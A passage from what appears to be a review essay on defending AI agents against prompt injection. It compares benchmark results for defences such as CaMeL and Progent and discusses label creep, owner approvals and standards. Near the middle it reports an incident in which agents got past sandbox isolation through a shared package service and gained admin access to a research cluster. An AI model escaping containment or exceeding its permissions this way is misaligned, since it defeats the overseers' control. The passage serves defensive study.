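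Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, looked at this cost directly. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something, which suits any defence that fixes the plan in advance. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require it, and all include helpful instructions from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. These are some of the results, with GPT-4o as the agent except in the last row:

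| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the prompt | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in this test, but only because it completed no tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that training the model may be the more practical approach, but two features of their test favour that conclusion. They told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, so the user could not approve exceptions to a strict policy, as would normally happen. They also used one fixed attack, whereas Nasr and colleagues had broken Meta SecAlign with an adaptive one. No one has yet published a test of CaMeL against an attacker as strong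 as the one Nasr and colleagues used.

### Policies, labels and approvals

Most of these drawbacks come from the difficulty of specifying in advance what an agent may do. An owner can write "Don't share anything sensitive", but a monitor needs rules that define which files are sensitive and what counts as sharing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets the standard that such rules should permit the same actions as the owner's instruction in every situation that can arise. No program can check this with certainty, because the instruction is ambiguous. The rules also take work to maintain. CaMeL has a separate policy function for each tool, and Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicate and inconsistent policies.

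Developers can have a model write the policy, as Progent does, but text that fools the model can then loosen the rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that such a model becomes an unpredictable part of the trusted computing base. Specialists sometimes disagree about whether a system has this weakness. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) criticises the FIDES system for leaving all enforcement to the model, whereas Narisetty and colleagues classify its check as deterministic.

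Labels cause a different problem, known as label creep. If a tenth of the owner's messages come from strangers and the model reads 20 messages picked at random, the chance that its output stays trusted is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Soon almost everything has the most restrictive label, so the rule blocks almost everything.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much a better arrangement of agents could help contain secrets. Secrets spread less when agents could pass data directly to each other instead of through a coordinator, when more agents shared the work, and when only certain agents handled sensitive tools. But more agents also mean more connections to monitor. A fully connected group of five has 10, and a group of 20 has 190. No arrangement stopped the spread completely. That was partly because the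 simulation had no way to remove a label, but the same is true of any system that never makes exceptions.

One remedy for label creep is to estimate which inputs influenced a tool call and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the label creep on one small agent, with a miss rate of 3.9% per episode. This method trades some certainty for usefulness. Another remedy is to let software relax a label within limits. In *APPA* (2026), a developer sets in advance how far each relabelling may go, so a faulty classifier cannot relabel a secret as public. APPA's guarantee holds only if every relabelling is sound. Signatures could also help, for example on a company's official documentation, but a signature proves only who wrote a text, not that it is safe to follow.

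The other remedy is to ask the owner for approval. Most developers in the test that Anthropic commissioned approved a dangerous command, so asking often may be little better than never asking. Tallam and Miller suggest asking only about risky actions. Reading public data would need no approval, changing the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if untrusted text was involved, and sending email or money would need stronger approval. That would reduce the number of questions, but not for the owner with ten new customers, because every question in that case is about sending an email.

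### Better models or stricter software?

One argument for relying on the model is that it makes agents more useful, because a trained model can judge from context whether to follow an instruction it finds, such as a shop's request to log in. Training is also the only one of these approaches that reduces harm done through text alone, and it has worked well lately. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, so CaMeL could not improve on the result. However, the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and the team warns against taking the zero as proof of general robustness.

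Supporters of external enforcement answer that a rule covers untried attacks, and that a person can also read it to see why the monitor blocked something. Removing a permission never allows an action that the old rule forbade, so developers can tighten a rule without undoing earlier protection, which retraining does not guarantee.

A more serious objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will break out of whatever contains it. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents were running in separate sandboxes without direct access to the internet, but they could all reach a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to exchange messages between sandboxes and make requests to the internet, and eventually gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

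*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to familiar mistakes. The package service could contact the internet on the agents' behalf, which bypassed the check on direct connections, and its shared storage let information pass between runs that should have been isolated. The paper therefore treats the incident as a reason to apply the principles more thoroughly rather than abandon them. This diagnosis is convincing, but a designer still has to find such a gap before an agent does, which the paper acknowledges is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

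The two approaches combine well, but one may provide much more of the protection than the other. Suppose the model obeys a planted instruction once in 50 attempts, and the owner then approves the dangerous action 86% of the time, roughly as in Anthropic's test. If the two failures are independent, the attack succeeds about 1.7% of the time, and nearly all the protection comes from the model. They may not be independent, because an attacker could write text that both persuades the model and makes the request look harmless to the owner. If a rule instead forbids the action outright, an attack that depends on that action fails however often the model obeys. This suggests using fixed rules for actions that the owner never needs, and relying on training where the owner needs flexibility and can tolerate an occasional mistake.

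### Shipped agents and shared standards

Products have also begun to combine the approaches. Claude Code assesses actions with a model, restricts them with permission rules and can use a sandbox from the operating system. NemoClaw, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, puts OpenClaw in a container with read-only system files and a gateway that blocks unapproved connections.

Default settings have lagged behind. OpenClaw runs without a sandbox unless the user sets one up, and it had more than 100 CVEs in about half a year. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, because it works only on Linux. Claude Code's auto mode relies on a classifier, which is close to the kind of monitor that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls unpredictable. But the realistic alternative was to have developers review commands, and in Anthropic's test they blocked far fewer of the dangerous ones than the classifier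 would have.

Official documents show more agreement than products do. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, copies the layout of ATT&CK and covers both adversarial examples and prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security flaws, puts prompt injection first on its list of risks for applications built on language models. In the list's 2025 edition, OWASP also warns against "excessive agency" and advises developers to enforce permissions in the systems behind the tools instead of letting the model decide. Also in 2025, the European standards body ETSI published baseline requirements for AI security, which limit an AI system's permissions to those it needs. NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI agents the same year.

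Kim and colleagues connect seven features of an agent's design, such as how far it trusts its inputs and whether it keeps a memory, to the categories of ATLAS and OWASP. A security team and a machine learning team can therefore put the same attack in the same category, which makes it easier for them to work together. But the teams cannot tell from the category which defence is good enough, and a company can adopt the vocabulary without changing its product.

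### What each field took from the other

Machine learning researchers took from security the idea that a system can be secure even if one of its parts is not. They also began to design the agent's permissions, whereas earlier tests had taken the product as given. Security researchers took the benchmark and the adaptive attack from machine learning. Progent, for instance, reports cutting the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. A reader of Anderson's 1972 report would have expected a reference monitor to let nothing through. Some attacks still succeed against Progent because a model writes its rules, and the rules have to leave the agent able to work. Security engineers had long accepted some remaining risk in practice. More recently, they have begun to measure it by attacking the system repeatedly, and to publish it next to the share of tasks that the system can still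 complete.

The two fields still count successful attacks differently. Pirch and colleagues recorded an attack as successful if it worked once in three trials, because one success proves that the boundary can be breached. Li and colleagues averaged over 560 test cases, because they wanted to know which defence would be acceptable to a company. An attack that worked in one trial out of three would count as a success in the first study and as a 33% success rate in the second.

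The fields also still disagree about whether one model may guard another. For the owner with ten new customers, a strict security engineer would require ten approvals, or a list of customers that somebody had checked. A machine learning researcher would be more willing to train a classifier to recognise genuine requests for a price list, measure how often it errs, and let it approve the requests it recognises as genuine.
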